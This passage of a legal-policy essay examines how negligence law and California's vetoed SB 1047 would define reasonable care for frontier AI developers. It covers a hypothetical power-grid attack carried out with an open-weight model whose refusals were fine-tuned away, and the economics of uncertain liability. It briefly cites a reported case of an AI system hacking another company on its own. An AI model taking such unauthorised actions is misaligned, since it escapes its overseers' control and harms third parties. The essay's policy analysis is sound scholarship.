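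Because the bill's factors were "not conclusive", a court could have followed *The T.J. Hooper* and found the whole industry careless. Under Hand's opinion, one company's caution can also count against its competitors, because he reasoned that the few tug owners who thought radios necessary had been right and the others too slack. In a 2024 report for RAND, a research institute, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey similarly warned that AI developers who do not use industry-leading safety practices may substantially increase their exposure to liability.

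That argument works best for precautions that resemble the radio. Strong protection against theft of a model's weights probably qualifies, since companies in other industries have used much of the technology for years. A new method for making a model refuse dangerous requests may be expensive and unproven, and one developer's decision to use it would not show that the others were careless. Courts would also have no comparable competitors to look to when a developer is the first to train a model of a given power, even though that model may be the one that most needs careful testing.

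### Statutes, guidance and the developer's own plan

Breaking a safety statute can make it easier to prove negligence. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 418. Presumption of Negligence per se* (2003) tells jurors when to presume that a defendant who violated a law was negligent. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the violation was excusable. If the presumption fails, the plaintiff can still prove negligence in the ordinary way.

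Someone injured by a model might have tried to use a breach of SB 1047 in this way. The bill's duty of reasonable care would not have helped, because the plaintiff would have had to prove carelessness to establish the breach. Its precise rules were more promising. For example, if a developer had no way to shut down a model running on its own computers, and the model did damage in the hours before the developer could stop it, the plaintiff could have relied on the bill's shutdown requirement, leaving the developer to explain why it had not complied. A late incident report would have mattered only if the delay had contributed to the injury.

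Official guidance carries less weight. The bill only told developers to "consider" it, so they could lawfully have rejected it after doing so, though a court would still have wanted to know why. In the Wyndham case, the judges treated the Federal Trade Commission's published advice on data security as one reason the hotel company should have known that its own security might be inadequate.

The developer's own safety plan would probably have been the most useful evidence. The California bill required plans to state their requirements "in an objective manner" and in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed them. The second factor concerned how faithfully the developer had followed its plan, so a court could have applied it by comparing the company's promises with its logs. For example, a court could have found that a company promised an outside review and then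 cancelled it, without having to decide what ideal testing would involve.

The second factor, whether the developer followed its plan, would on its own have treated ambitious companies unfairly. A company that promised six weeks of testing and did five would have looked worse than one that promised one week and did it. The first and fourth factors, the quality of the plan and the rigor of the developer's work on risks, should have corrected for this, but a court would have found them much harder to apply.

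### Experts, judges and juries

Jurors cannot tell by themselves whether a biological risk test was any good, so each side would call experts. California judges must exclude speculative expert opinions. In *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), the state's supreme court upheld the exclusion of an expert who put a small dental implant company's lost profits at anything from $200 million to more than $1 billion, depending on how innovative jurors thought the company was. A judge could well exclude an expert who put the chance of an AI-enabled attack at somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million for the same reason.

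Experts could answer narrower questions more reliably, such as what tests existed at the time, what they cost and what they would have found. SB 1047 would have helped by requiring developers to record their tests in enough detail for others to replicate them. A plaintiff's expert could have repeated a developer's test and then run one the developer had skipped.

Judges would also have to decide how to explain the law to jurors. California's basic instruction compares a defendant's conduct with that of a reasonably careful person in the same situation. Under a separate instruction, people must be extremely careful when they take part in activities that are dangerous in themselves. The second instruction would make a case about a frontier model harder for the developer to defend, and no precedent settles whether a judge should give it in such a case.

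The June 2024 text in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis could have filled this gap, because under it a planned agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have proposed model jury instructions. A Judicial Council committee already maintains the civil instructions, which the council first approved in July 2003 (Judicial Council of California, 2018). The agency would have added technical staff, who could have drafted instructions before any case reached trial. In August, legislators dropped the agency and put the four factors in the statutory text. A judge could have read them to jurors, but updating them would have required a new law.

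A jury might not have heard a case under SB 1047. In 2020 California's supreme court held that defendants have no right to a jury when the state sues for civil penalties and an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law, the state's main statute against unfair business practices. But SB 1047 also allowed damages, which juries usually decide. Other developers could learn more from a judge's decision than from a jury's verdict, because jurors do not give reasons, while a judge can be asked to explain which facts were decisive.

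### An attack on a power grid

Suppose SB 1047 had become law, and a developer spends $200 million on computing power to train a model. In its safety plan, the developer promises that an outside team will spend four weeks fine-tuning copies of the model and using them to attack a mock power-control system before the weights are published. The developer also promises not to publish the weights if a copy breaks in. With a competitor about to release a similar model, the developer stops the test after one week without a break-in and publishes the weights.

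A stranger then spends $5,000 on fine-tuning to remove the model's refusals and has it attack an electric utility. Two million people lose power for four days. Thirty people die, the attack wrecks $40 million of equipment, and businesses lose $2 billion in trade. Investigators recover the altered model from a rented server but never find the stranger. The families of the dead, the utility and several thousand businesses sue the developer for negligence, and the Attorney General sues under SB 1047.

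A court would dismiss most of the businesses' claims at the complaint stage. California generally does not let people recover purely economic losses in negligence, meaning lost money without any injury or property damage of their own. The state's supreme court applied this rule in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), after a leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes and local businesses lost their customers. The court saw no workable way to decide which businesses should be paid. After the blackout, a grocer could probably claim for spoiled food, but a shop that only had to close for four days would get nothing.

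The rule therefore keeps most of the $2 billion out of the private suits. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General seek "monetary damages", but the final text did not say whose losses these covered. The June version had specified damages to "persons aggrieved", which is only slightly clearer. The maximum penalty for a first violation would have been $20 million.

**Duty.** The developer would next argue that it had no duty to protect strangers from a criminal. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), California's supreme court confirmed that people generally have no duty to protect others from third parties unless they have a special relationship with the victim or the wrongdoer. The families would answer that this rule applies to bystanders, whereas the developer created the danger by publishing the weights.

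Foreseeability would be fairly easy to show, because the safety plan describes almost exactly this attack. But a judge can refuse to recognise a duty even for foreseeable harm. In 2023 the same court accepted that workers could foreseeably infect their families with COVID-19, but held that employers have no duty to prevent this because the potential liability was too broad. A judge might have similar worries about open-weight models, which thousands of people download and alter for harmless reasons. According to the RAND report, there is considerable uncertainty about how courts would treat misuse by third parties, and states are likely to differ.

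SB 1047's duties expressly covered harms that a model "materially enabled", including through altered copies, so the Attorney General's case could have continued even if the judge had dismissed the families' claims. Supporters who said that the bill merely repeated existing negligence law therefore understated its effect.

**Breach.** The four factors mostly favour the Attorney General:

| Factor | Evidence in this case | Whom it favours |
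|---|---|---|
| Quality of the safety plan | The plan covered altered copies and set a clear condition for publishing | Developer |
| Following the plan | The developer did one week of a four-week test | Attorney General, strongly |
| Comparison with other developers | Two open-weight competitors do no such test; three others keep their weights private | Depends on the comparison |
| Rigor in handling risks | The developer identified the danger, then cut the investigation short for commercial reasons | Attorney General |

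On the third factor, the developer would compare itself with companies that publish weights, and the Attorney General would compare it with companies that do not. The bill referred only to "comparably powerful models", which covers models from both groups.

The Hand formula supports the same conclusion as the factors. The blackout cost about $2.4 billion, counting each death at $13 million. If three more weeks of testing would have cost $3 million, the testing would have been worthwhile if it reduced the chance of such an attack by more than about 1 in 800. The calculation includes the lost trade, even though most of the businesses cannot recover damages for it. It understates the case for testing, because the developer should also have considered worse attacks than the one that happened.

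The developer's carelessness must also have caused the harm. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* uses the "substantial factor" test, which a plaintiff generally cannot meet if the same harm would have happened anyway. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* expected judges to similarly ask whether a malicious actor could have succeeded without the developer.

Suppose the families' expert finishes the four-week test, and an altered copy breaks into the mock system on the ninth day. Under its own plan, the developer would have kept the weights private after that result. This is unusually good evidence for the families, and the developer's best reply is that the stranger would have used a competitor's model instead. The two sides could test this by giving the competitor's model the same fine-tuning and target.

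The families would have a much harder case if the developer had completed all four weeks and found nothing. They would have to name some other precaution, and the precautions that are easiest to justify are often the hardest to connect to the harm. A fifth week would have cost little, but the families might not be able to show that it would have prevented the attack. Keeping the weights private would probably have prevented it, but at a much higher cost. If publication was worth $500 million to researchers and businesses, withholding the weights was justified only if it reduced the chance of a $2.4 billion loss by at least about 21 percentage points.

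In a 2024 paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, law professor Gabriel Weil argues more generally that negligence claims depend on identifying a specific precaution the developer should have taken. If nobody knows how to make a powerful model safe, there may be no such precaution, and the victims' claims fail. He prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays for certain harms however careful it was. A court might respond that a careful developer would not have released the model at all, but the court would then be back to comparing the risk with the full value of release.

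The developer would also blame the person who misused its model. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense* (2025), a later crime can relieve a careless defendant of responsibility, but the defendant has to prove, among other things, that it could not reasonably have foreseen that someone would take advantage of the situation to commit this type of act. That is almost impossible if the developer's own safety plan describes that type of misuse. SB 1047 would have required developers to write down how people might misuse altered copies of their models, so it would have weakened this defence for developers who did this properly.

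If the utility had left a default password on its control system, the developer would point to that as well. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025), a third party's mistake excuses a defendant only if it was "highly unusual" or "extraordinary", and leaving a default password in place is neither. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2003), a negligent defendant cannot escape responsibility just because someone else also contributed substantially to the harm. But the utility's mistake would reduce its own compensation. Hand similarly reduced the barge owner's compensation in *Carroll Towing*. The owner recovered all its losses from the collision, which its attendant could not have prevented, but only two-thirds of its losses from the sinking.

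On these facts, I expect most juries would find for the families, mainly because the developer broke its own promise in order to save three weeks.

The jurors would then divide the blame and could assign most of it to the stranger. In California this would reduce what the developer owed for the families' loss of love and companionship, but the developer could still have to pay all of their financial losses. The verdict form would record only yes-or-no answers and sums of money. Another developer reading it would learn that stopping after one week had been careless, but not whether three weeks would have been enough.

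### How quickly the law would develop

Catastrophes involving frontier models should be far rarer than car accidents, and each case would be slow. Hackers last broke into Wyndham's computers around the end of 2009, the Federal Trade Commission sued in 2012, and the appeals court ruled in 2015 only that the case could go ahead. Wyndham settled a few months later, so no court ever ruled on whether its security had been unreasonable. A similar delay would matter more for frontier models, which change far more in six years than hotel computers do.

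Only the Attorney General could have enforced SB 1047's duties on developers, which would have further limited the number of cases. An Attorney General with one strong case and a cooperative defendant has good reason to settle. The bill left other laws in place, so private negligence suits could have continued, but private plaintiffs also settle.

Companies can still learn what is expected of them from other companies' settlements. In *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014), Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog studied the Federal Trade Commission's privacy cases, nearly all of which had ended in settlements. They found that privacy lawyers read the complaints and settlements much as other lawyers read court decisions, and argued that the settlements had come to function as case law. The Commission began mostly by holding companies to their own privacy policies, and gradually developed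 broader expectations about what companies should do. Courts or regulators could likewise begin by holding AI developers to their own safety plans and develop broader expectations over time.

The comparison with the Federal Trade Commission is only partly encouraging. The Commission had well over a hundred cases from many industries, while a state Attorney General might have two or three from a handful of AI companies. A settlement also shows what one company agreed to under pressure, which may be more or less than a court would have required. Terms an agency has used for years can still fail when a company challenges them, as the Commission's did when LabMD won its case in 2018.

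Under SB 1047, courts could have started defining reasonable care sooner, because the Attorney General could have sought declaratory relief without waiting for a disaster. A judge might have decided, for example, whether a developer could publish weights after testing only the unaltered model. Developers could have learned more from a few such rulings than from one enormous damages trial, though a court could have issued them only in a real dispute.

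Meanwhile, negligence law is developing through cases about chatbots. A Florida judge declined to treat Character.AI's output as speech and let a mother's negligence claim proceed, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could decide whether the company had been careless. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They allege, among other things, that the company compressed months of planned safety testing into a week to launch before a competitor. A court's reasoning on that allegation could matter to frontier developers generally.

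These cases can settle whether developers owe a duty to people their products hurt, and how much an internal warning counts against the company. They will provide little guidance on how to test for biological weapons. Mid-sized incidents may be more useful. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, mentions an OpenAI system that hacked into another AI company on its own in July 2026. A negligence suit over such an incident would raise questions about testing and control without anyone having died, although the economic loss rule might defeat it if the victim suffered no property damage.

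Four nonprofits are asking a court to act before a catastrophe happens. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) announced the suit on November 12, 2026. The plaintiffs, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, want a San Francisco judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they rely on the Unfair Competition Law, and the practices they call unlawful include recursive self-improvement and developing superintelligence. No court had ruled on the claims at that point.

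The Unfair Competition Law lets the nonprofits ask for an injunction without proving that a model has injured anyone. They must show that they lost money or property themselves, but California's supreme court held in 2023 that an organisation can sometimes meet this requirement by spending staff time to counter the practice it is suing over. The nonprofits' complaint also quotes the companies' executives on the dangers of AI. Such quotations would also be useful in an ordinary negligence case, because a company that has publicly predicted a kind of disaster can hardly claim that it was unforeseeable.

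Even a victory for the nonprofits might do little to define reasonable care. They are asking the judge to stop development, which is a clearer command than the order LabMD defeated. But the judge could grant or refuse that request without deciding which tests a careful developer runs, how long it runs them or which results should make it hold a model back.

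## Whether uncertain liability discourages AI development

Until courts had decided several cases, developers under a duty of reasonable care would have had to guess what it required. Opponents of SB 1047 predicted that this would hold back AI development. None of them set out the whole argument in one place, but between them they made each of its four claims:

1. The duty is unclear. Andreessen Horowitz called the bill "rife with ambiguities". CalChamber's *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework Permits Safe Innovation of AI*, which the California Chamber of Commerce published in February 2025, after the veto, named "reasonable care" as one of the bill's unclear terms.
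2. Developers therefore cannot predict their liability. Andreessen Horowitz wrote that the ambiguity would create "significant risk for developers".
3. They respond by giving up work that the law would have allowed. A coalition that included the International Center for Law & Economics predicted a chilling effect on AI research in California and perhaps across the country.
4. What they give up is worth more than the harm the law prevents. In R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), the veto letter that NetChoice also signed, opponents called the harms "entirely theoretical" and the damage to California's economy "all too real".

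OpenAI made the related prediction that companies would leave the state, according to *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024).

Andreessen Horowitz accepted that litigation could eventually clarify the terms, so its objection is about the period before that happens. That period could be long, and the firm thought it would come when AI development mattered most.

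### Care under an uncertain standard

Uncertain liability may lead a company to do less, but the economics is complicated. *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986) sets out the standard model of how a business behaves when it does not know how much care a court will demand. An earlier working paper, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), uses the example of a railroad whose sparks may set fire to nearby fields. The railroad can reduce the risk by running fewer trains or buying better spark arresters.

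The model also works for an AI developer that spends an amount x on care. Let p(x) be the chance of a disaster, D the damage it would do, and F(x) the chance that a court would hold the developer liable for it. Both chances fall as the developer spends more. The developer wants to minimise its own expected cost:

x + F(x)p(x)D

The cost to society is x + p(x)D, because somebody bears the harm whether or not the developer pays for it. Society's cost is lowest at the level of care, x*, where one more dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. If the developer spends that extra dollar, its own cost changes by

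1 − F(x*) + F′(x*)p(x*)D

where F′ is the rate at which the chance of liability changes with care. It is negative, because more care makes liability less likely.

The term 1 − F(x*) reduces care. The extra dollar prevents a dollar of harm, but the developer saves only the share of that harm it would expect to pay for. If it expects to escape liability 40 percent of the time, it saves 60 cents. The term F′(x*)p(x*)D increases care, because the extra dollar also improves the developer's chance of paying nothing if harm occurs. The developer takes too much care if the second effect is larger than the first, and too little if it is smaller.

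Suppose a disaster would cost $10 billion and the developer can choose among four levels of care. The table gives amounts in millions of dollars, with the chance of liability in brackets.

| Spending on care | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Cost to society | Developer's cost if courts are fairly predictable | Developer's cost if courts are very unpredictable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60% | 60 | 70 | 64 (90%) | 28 (30%) |
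| 20 | 0.40% | 40 | 60 | 40 (50%) | 30 (25%) |
| 30 | 0.35% | 35 | 65 | 33.5 (10%) | 37 (20%) |
| 40 | 0.32% | 32 | 72 | 40.6 (2%) | 44.8 (15%) |

Spending $20 million is best for society. If the law clearly required exactly that, the developer would spend it and owe nothing after a disaster.

If courts are fairly predictable, the developer spends $30 million, which is too much because the last $10 million prevents only $5 million of expected harm. The developer still spends it because it cuts the chance of liability from 50 to 10 percent, which saves $16.5 million in expected damages. In this example, courts are about as likely to require too little care as too much. Calfee and Craswell showed that a developer may take too much care even when such errors are perfectly balanced.

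If courts are very unpredictable, the developer spends only $10 million, which is too little, because another $10 million would prevent $20 million of expected harm. The extra spending would save the developer only $8 million in damages, since it would barely change the chance of liability and the developer expects to avoid liability most of the time anyway.

### Applying the model to frontier developers

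Care can include delaying a release or keeping a model's weights private, so too much care is one form of the chilling effect. *Legal Error* (Schwartz 1998), an encyclopedia entry on this research, concludes that uncertainty usually leads to too much care unless judges' and jurors' views vary greatly. Their views on frontier models would probably vary this much, given the lack of precedents and the disagreement among experts. The more ambiguous the bill was, the more likely it was to make developers take too little care rather than too much, which weakens the opponents' argument that its vagueness would discourage development.

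A company's limited wealth also pushes it towards taking too little care. A developer worth $50 billion cannot pay for a disaster that costs $1 trillion, so it has a financial reason to prepare as if the damage were $50 billion. Risk aversion has the opposite effect. Calfee and Craswell assumed a company that cares only about average outcomes, but showed in an appendix that a risk-averse company takes more care. A start-up's founders may well be risk-averse, because most of their wealth is in one company.

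Whether uncertain liability pushes developers to take too much care also depends on how courts treat causation. The model assumes that a careless developer pays for the whole disaster, including harm that proper care would not have prevented. The legal scholars Marcel Kahan and Mark Grady objected that the law often does not work this way. Schwartz explains Kahan's example of a cricket ground where a ten-foot fence is best for society, but courts wrongly demand eleven feet. If the owner must pay only for injuries from balls that pass between ten and eleven feet high, the extra foot of fence costs more than it saves, so the owner builds the ten-foot fence and pays for the occasional injury.

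In the table, raising spending on care from $20 million to $30 million prevents $5 million of expected harm. If the developer owed damages only for that harm, it would not spend the extra $10 million to save at most $5 million. A court cannot easily tell which disasters the extra spending would have stopped. But California plaintiffs generally have to show that more care would have prevented the harm, and they would often fail because the extra care would have prevented only one disaster in eight. The causation rule therefore removes much of the reason for excessive care, at least where courts apply it strictly.

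The model supports the opponents more strongly when the developer can abandon a project. For example, suppose an AI system would earn its developer $25 million before the costs of care and liability. Under a clear standard, the developer spends $20 million on care and makes a profit of $5 million. Under either kind of uncertainty, its cheapest option costs more than $25 million, so it drops the project. It does so even when courts are so unpredictable that developers who do go ahead take too little care.

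Other work on legal uncertainty supports this. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017), more uncertainty harms companies when the state is more likely to act against those who fall further short of the law. An Attorney General with the resources for two or three AI cases would presumably choose them that way. In the paper itself, Baker and Raskolnikov explain that a company may respond to uncertainty by taking slightly more or less care, but gains little from the change, while the greater chance of trouble with the regulator is a real loss. They think this is why large companies sometimes accept less favourable rules if the rules are clear. *Probabilistic Compliance*, an article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, links lower uncertainty to both greater private gains and more compliance, which also suggests that vagueness can hurt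 companies without making them safer.

However, an abandoned project is not always a loss to society. In the example, going ahead with $20 million of care costs society $60 million, including $40 million of expected harm that a compliant developer does not have to pay for. Abandoning the project is a mistake only if other people would have gained more than $35 million from the model, on top of the developer's $25 million. Many useful models would meet this condition, since users often gain far more than they pay. But the opponents need to argue that it holds for the projects that uncertainty would stop, which are the least profitable ones.

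The R Street coalition's claim that the harms are "entirely theoretical" also weakens the argument that uncertain liability discourages development. If the chance of a disaster is almost zero, so are the developer's expected damages, and a company that believes this has little reason to cut back its work. The coalition could reply that courts might see the risk differently, or that the bill's other duties would be expensive even if no disaster ever happened. The second reply is reasonable, but it concerns compliance costs rather than unclear liability.

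### When a detailed rule is worth drafting

If uncertain liability is costly, a legislature can consider funding a detailed rule to remove the uncertainty. Kaplow argued in 1992 that a rule is worth its higher drafting cost, compared with a general standard, when people will use it often enough. Suppose an agency would have to spend $15 million on a detailed testing rule that would save developers $500,000 in legal and expert advice per release. The savings would match the agency's spending after 30 releases. Six developers with two major releases each per year would take two and a half years to reach that number, and by then the tests might be out of date.

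That calculation favours a standard, but it leaves out the cost of developers' wrong guesses about what the standard requires. A clear rule would pay for itself if it also saved one developer from a needless $50 million delay or prevented one careless release.

A legislature can also keep the standard and have another body explain what it requires. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, gives the example of a ban on releasing "hazardous" substances. If everyone knows that courts will rely on a recent government study of which substances are dangerous, the ban works almost like a rule that lists them. SB 1047 would have created a Board of Frontier Models to issue technical guidance. If that guidance had been detailed and courts had respected it, developers would have had much less to guess about, but vague guidance would have left Andreessen Horowitz's complaint unresolved.

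Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, point out that companies know their own costs better than the regulator does, and that a standard lets the regulator learn from what companies do before deciding what to require. But companies that guess wrong must pay to adjust, so a standard is relatively attractive when adjustment is cheap. A developer can often add a filter to a finished model in days but can't retrieve weights it has already published, so a standard suits precautions like filters better than limits on publishing weights.

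The same paper warns that large companies may act strategically to influence the eventual standard, which they cannot do with a rule. SB 1047 was open to this because one of its four factors compared a developer's safety plan with its competitors' plans. With only a handful of developers, each one's choices would noticeably affect the comparison, and a developer that kept its testing short might help keep the standard low.

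### Evidence on liability and innovation

Economists have studied how liability affects innovation, mostly in medicine and manufacturing. The clearest example of liability discouraging innovation comes from medical implants. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, examined what happened after Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990. Patients who could not recover damages from Vitek sued DuPont, which had sold it a polymer. Silicone suppliers faced similar suits over breast implants. Large chemical companies then stopped supplying makers of other implants, because those customers brought in little revenue and exposed them to substantial legal risk.

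Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, excluding jaw and breast implants. Implant patenting fell by 36 percent relative to the other devices after 1990. It also fell relative to patenting by foreign firms, which had easier access to foreign suppliers, so a general loss of interest in implants probably does not explain the decline. Patenting of polymers did not fall. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had not helped to design or make the implants, and implant patenting recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the lost devices at at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting any benefit from safer products. In the published version, Galasso and Luo (2022) still describe the effect as "large and negative".

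Frontier AI resembles the implant market in that thousands of companies build products on models from a few suppliers. The comparison works best for a developer's minor markets. Implants were a tiny part of DuPont's business, so it lost little by withdrawing. A frontier developer is unlikely to stop selling its main product, but it might cut off biology laboratories if they accounted for 1 percent of its revenue and most of its catastrophic risk. This would be partly a loss to medicine, but also partly what SB 1047 was intended to achieve.

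Most of the other evidence is less favourable to the chilling argument. Galasso and Luo describe an influential 1993 study in which W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s. Firms with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research relative to their sales. At the average level of liability, these costs raised that ratio by 15 percent, probably because companies invested in making their products safer. At very high levels, they lowered it. Liability for catastrophic AI harms could be that high, so the average result is only moderately reassuring. The study also compared different firms at one time, which makes it weaker evidence of cause and effect than the implant study.

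Galasso and Luo (2017) found that medical device patenting fell significantly after states reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits, apparently because doctors had less reason to buy technology that prevents injuries. If liability generally discouraged innovation, patenting should have risen after these reforms.

Actual lawsuits have a more mixed effect. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020, during which 16 of them faced 37 mass litigations. Companies introduced about 40 percent fewer new products in the affected categories during the suits, which typically lasted seven years. They did not introduce fewer products in other categories or file fewer patents, and product introductions in the affected categories recovered soon after the suits ended. Products introduced after litigation also had fewer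 and less severe reported problems. Seven years is a very long time for an AI developer, though, and a company that depends on one general-purpose model has no unaffected category to rely on during a suit.

These studies all concern how much liability companies face, whereas the objection to reasonable care is that the standard is unclear. The implant study comes closest to testing that objection because the suppliers could not predict what they would owe. But the amount they might owe rose at the same time, so the study cannot separate the effect of uncertainty from the effect of greater liability. Patenting also fell because suppliers withdrew after a customer's bankruptcy made them the obvious people to sue, not because a statute was vaguely worded.

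Researchers have studied how the standard of care itself affects doctors. Some states switched from judging doctors by local practice to judging them by national practice. In 2013 the economist Michael Frakes found that the switch closed 30 to 50 percent of the gap between those states and the national average in how often doctors used various treatments and tests. Patients' health did not measurably change. Frakes and Jena later suggested that changing the standard may affect doctors more than capping damages, the approach most reforms have taken.

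So professionals seem to pay attention to what a legal standard requires. But these states replaced one fairly clear standard with another. Doctors can look up national practice, and they can change a surgical habit without abandoning a product. To test the chilling argument properly, researchers would need a law that became vaguer or clearer while the likely damages stayed about the same. Schwartz complained in 1998 that almost no evidence existed on how often courts err in setting standards or how people respond to those errors. None of the later studies of innovation provides that evidence.

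### What SB 1047 would have added

Supporters could answer the argument that uncertain liability discourages development by saying that negligence law already required reasonable care. Brookings concluded that SB 1047 would "largely" have clarified what that duty meant for frontier developers. If so, the veto left developers with the same uncertain liability and without the bill's guidance on how to meet the duty.

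Andreessen Horowitz had already disputed the premise, telling Senator Wiener that existing liability for software is limited because contracts between developers and users usually prevent negligence claims for purely economic losses. This is a good argument about customers who lose money but a poor one about catastrophes, because most victims would have no contract with the developer and would be suing over deaths and destroyed property.

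The firm made a stronger argument when it listed what the bill would add: penalties of 10 and 30 percent of computing costs, orders to shut down or delete a model, and duties that began before a developer had sold anything. It noted that even strict product liability applies only to companies that sell or distribute a defective product.

The penalties mattered much less in the final version of the bill. Before the August amendments, penalties apparently did not depend on harm, so a developer that had spent $150 million on computing power and thought it had a 50% chance of losing a case would have faced an expected penalty of $7.5 million. Under the final text, if the chance of harm or an imminent threat was 1%, the expected penalty fell to $75,000. That is trivial for such a company and much less than the damages it could already owe under negligence law.

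The penalties would still have worried a developer more if it expected minor harms to be common, because a single injury was enough to trigger them. Calfee and Craswell's analysis also gives some support to critics of large penalties. Where uncertainty already leads companies to take too much care, raising the penalty makes the problem worse, and the best policy may be to make them pay for less than the full harm.

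Brookings's reply works least well for the duties that apply before any harm occurs, because a developer might have had to defend its precautions in court around the time of release, when delay is most expensive. If a model would earn $100 million a month, even a 2 percent chance of a three-month injunction has an expected cost of $6 million, or 80 times the expected penalty in the example above. The bar for injunctions is high, so the real chance may have been lower.

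The letter also complained about cybersecurity requirements, annual reviews and outside audits. These would have cost money, but they have little to do with uncertain liability, because a company would know that it had to hire an auditor every year.

### Start-ups and the coverage thresholds

Andreessen Horowitz claimed that the bill would burden start-ups because even early-stage AI companies "routinely" spent more than the $100 million threshold on training. As evidence, it said that many had raised more than that from investors. But start-ups also spend their investors' money on salaries and serving customers, and the threshold applied only to the computing power used to train a single model. A few start-ups do spend that much on one model, and the bill was meant to cover them.

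Andreessen Horowitz also wrote that the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". Brookings called this a misreading of the bill's definition of a developer. The version that the firm read did set the fine-tuning threshold only in operations, at 3 × 10^25. At $100 million per 10^26 operations, however, that much fine-tuning would cost about $30 million, more than most small companies could afford. The final text added an explicit minimum cost of $10 million.

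The firm also argued that progress in computing would soon bring many start-ups within the thresholds. It compared the thresholds to 1990s export controls on "supercomputers" less powerful than a modern phone. The comparison would work if the bill had counted only operations, but a model also had to cost more than $100 million to train, so cheaper computing would have taken models out of the bill's coverage. If the price of computing halved, a training run that had cost $150 million would cost $75 million and would no longer be covered.

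The International Center for Law & Economics and its allies made the opposite complaint. They called it "nonsensical" that a company might spend enough on training a model to be covered, while a competitor could train a similar model six months later for less and escape regulation. This is a fair criticism of the threshold, but if it is right, the bill would have favored latecomers, which are more likely to be start-ups.

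Start-ups had a better argument as customers. CalChamber stressed that small companies and researchers depend on access to the most capable models, and Andreessen Horowitz warned that they might lose it suddenly if the Attorney General had a model shut down. The implant makers were in a similar position, since most of them had done nothing wrong and had not been sued, but they could not get the materials they needed. A threshold that exempts small companies does not protect start-ups from losing a model they rely on, though they can switch more easily if several developers sell similar ones.

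### Predictions that developers would leave California

California had many leading AI companies to lose in 2024. Governor Newsom counted 32 of the world's top 50 in the state, and CalChamber counted 35, including 21 in San Francisco. Andreessen Horowitz supported its warning about companies leaving with the examples of Tesla, which had moved its headquarters to Texas, and Apple, which had planned a large campus in North Carolina, but neither decision was a response to a duty of care for AI.

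Brice reported that Senator Wiener called the prediction that developers would leave California a "tired argument", because the bill would apply to any company offering its services to Californians, wherever it was based. Andreessen Horowitz replied to an earlier version of this point by arguing that courts presume a state's laws stop at its borders, so a developer could avoid the bill by moving. If Wiener was right, a developer would have gained little by moving its headquarters. To avoid the bill, it would have had to stop serving Californians, which is a much bigger sacrifice than moving.

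The mass departure of AI developers from California has not happened. The largest developers have had to comply with SB 53, Wiener's later law, since January 2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have stayed in the Bay Area. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives discussed leaving in 2025 because of opposition to the company's restructuring, but OpenAI denied having plans to leave. Elon Musk's xAI became part of SpaceX, which is based in Texas, in early 2026. Musk had announced SpaceX's move in July 2024, blaming a California law about gender identity in schools, and he supported SB 1047 the next month.

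None of this is much evidence about the effects of a duty of reasonable care, because no frontier developer has yet operated under a statute that imposes one. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and Colorado repealed its own duty of care before it took effect. SB 53 requires developers to publish safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents, but not to take reasonable care against catastrophes in general, so a developer can comply without knowing what a jury would consider careful enough. Its penalties are also much smaller, at most $1 million per violation. The companies' decision to stay shows that they can tolerate SB 53, and perhaps that some of the warnings in 2024 about any state regulation of frontier AI were exaggerated.

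Even if a law included a duty of care, its effect would be hard to judge by counting how many companies moved their headquarters. Investment in AI has grown so fast since 2024 that companies might have stayed in San Francisco under almost any law, to be near engineers and investors. A company can also respond to liability without moving, by delaying a release or leaving out a feature. Andreessen Horowitz mentioned that Apple and Meta were withholding AI products from the European Union because of its regulations. That is better evidence of how companies behave than Tesla's move. However, the rules Apple blamed were about competition, and Apple released its AI features in Europe the following year.

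Negligence law provides a more direct test, because it has applied to developers all along and its standards are at least as uncertain as those in SB 1047. OpenAI has kept releasing models in San Francisco while defending the Raine family's suit there, which suggests that an uncertain duty of care does not by itself drive a large developer away. But the damages for one death are small for such a company, so its behaviour is weak evidence of how it would respond to possible liability for thousands of deaths.

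## Published safety plans as a substitute for a duty of care

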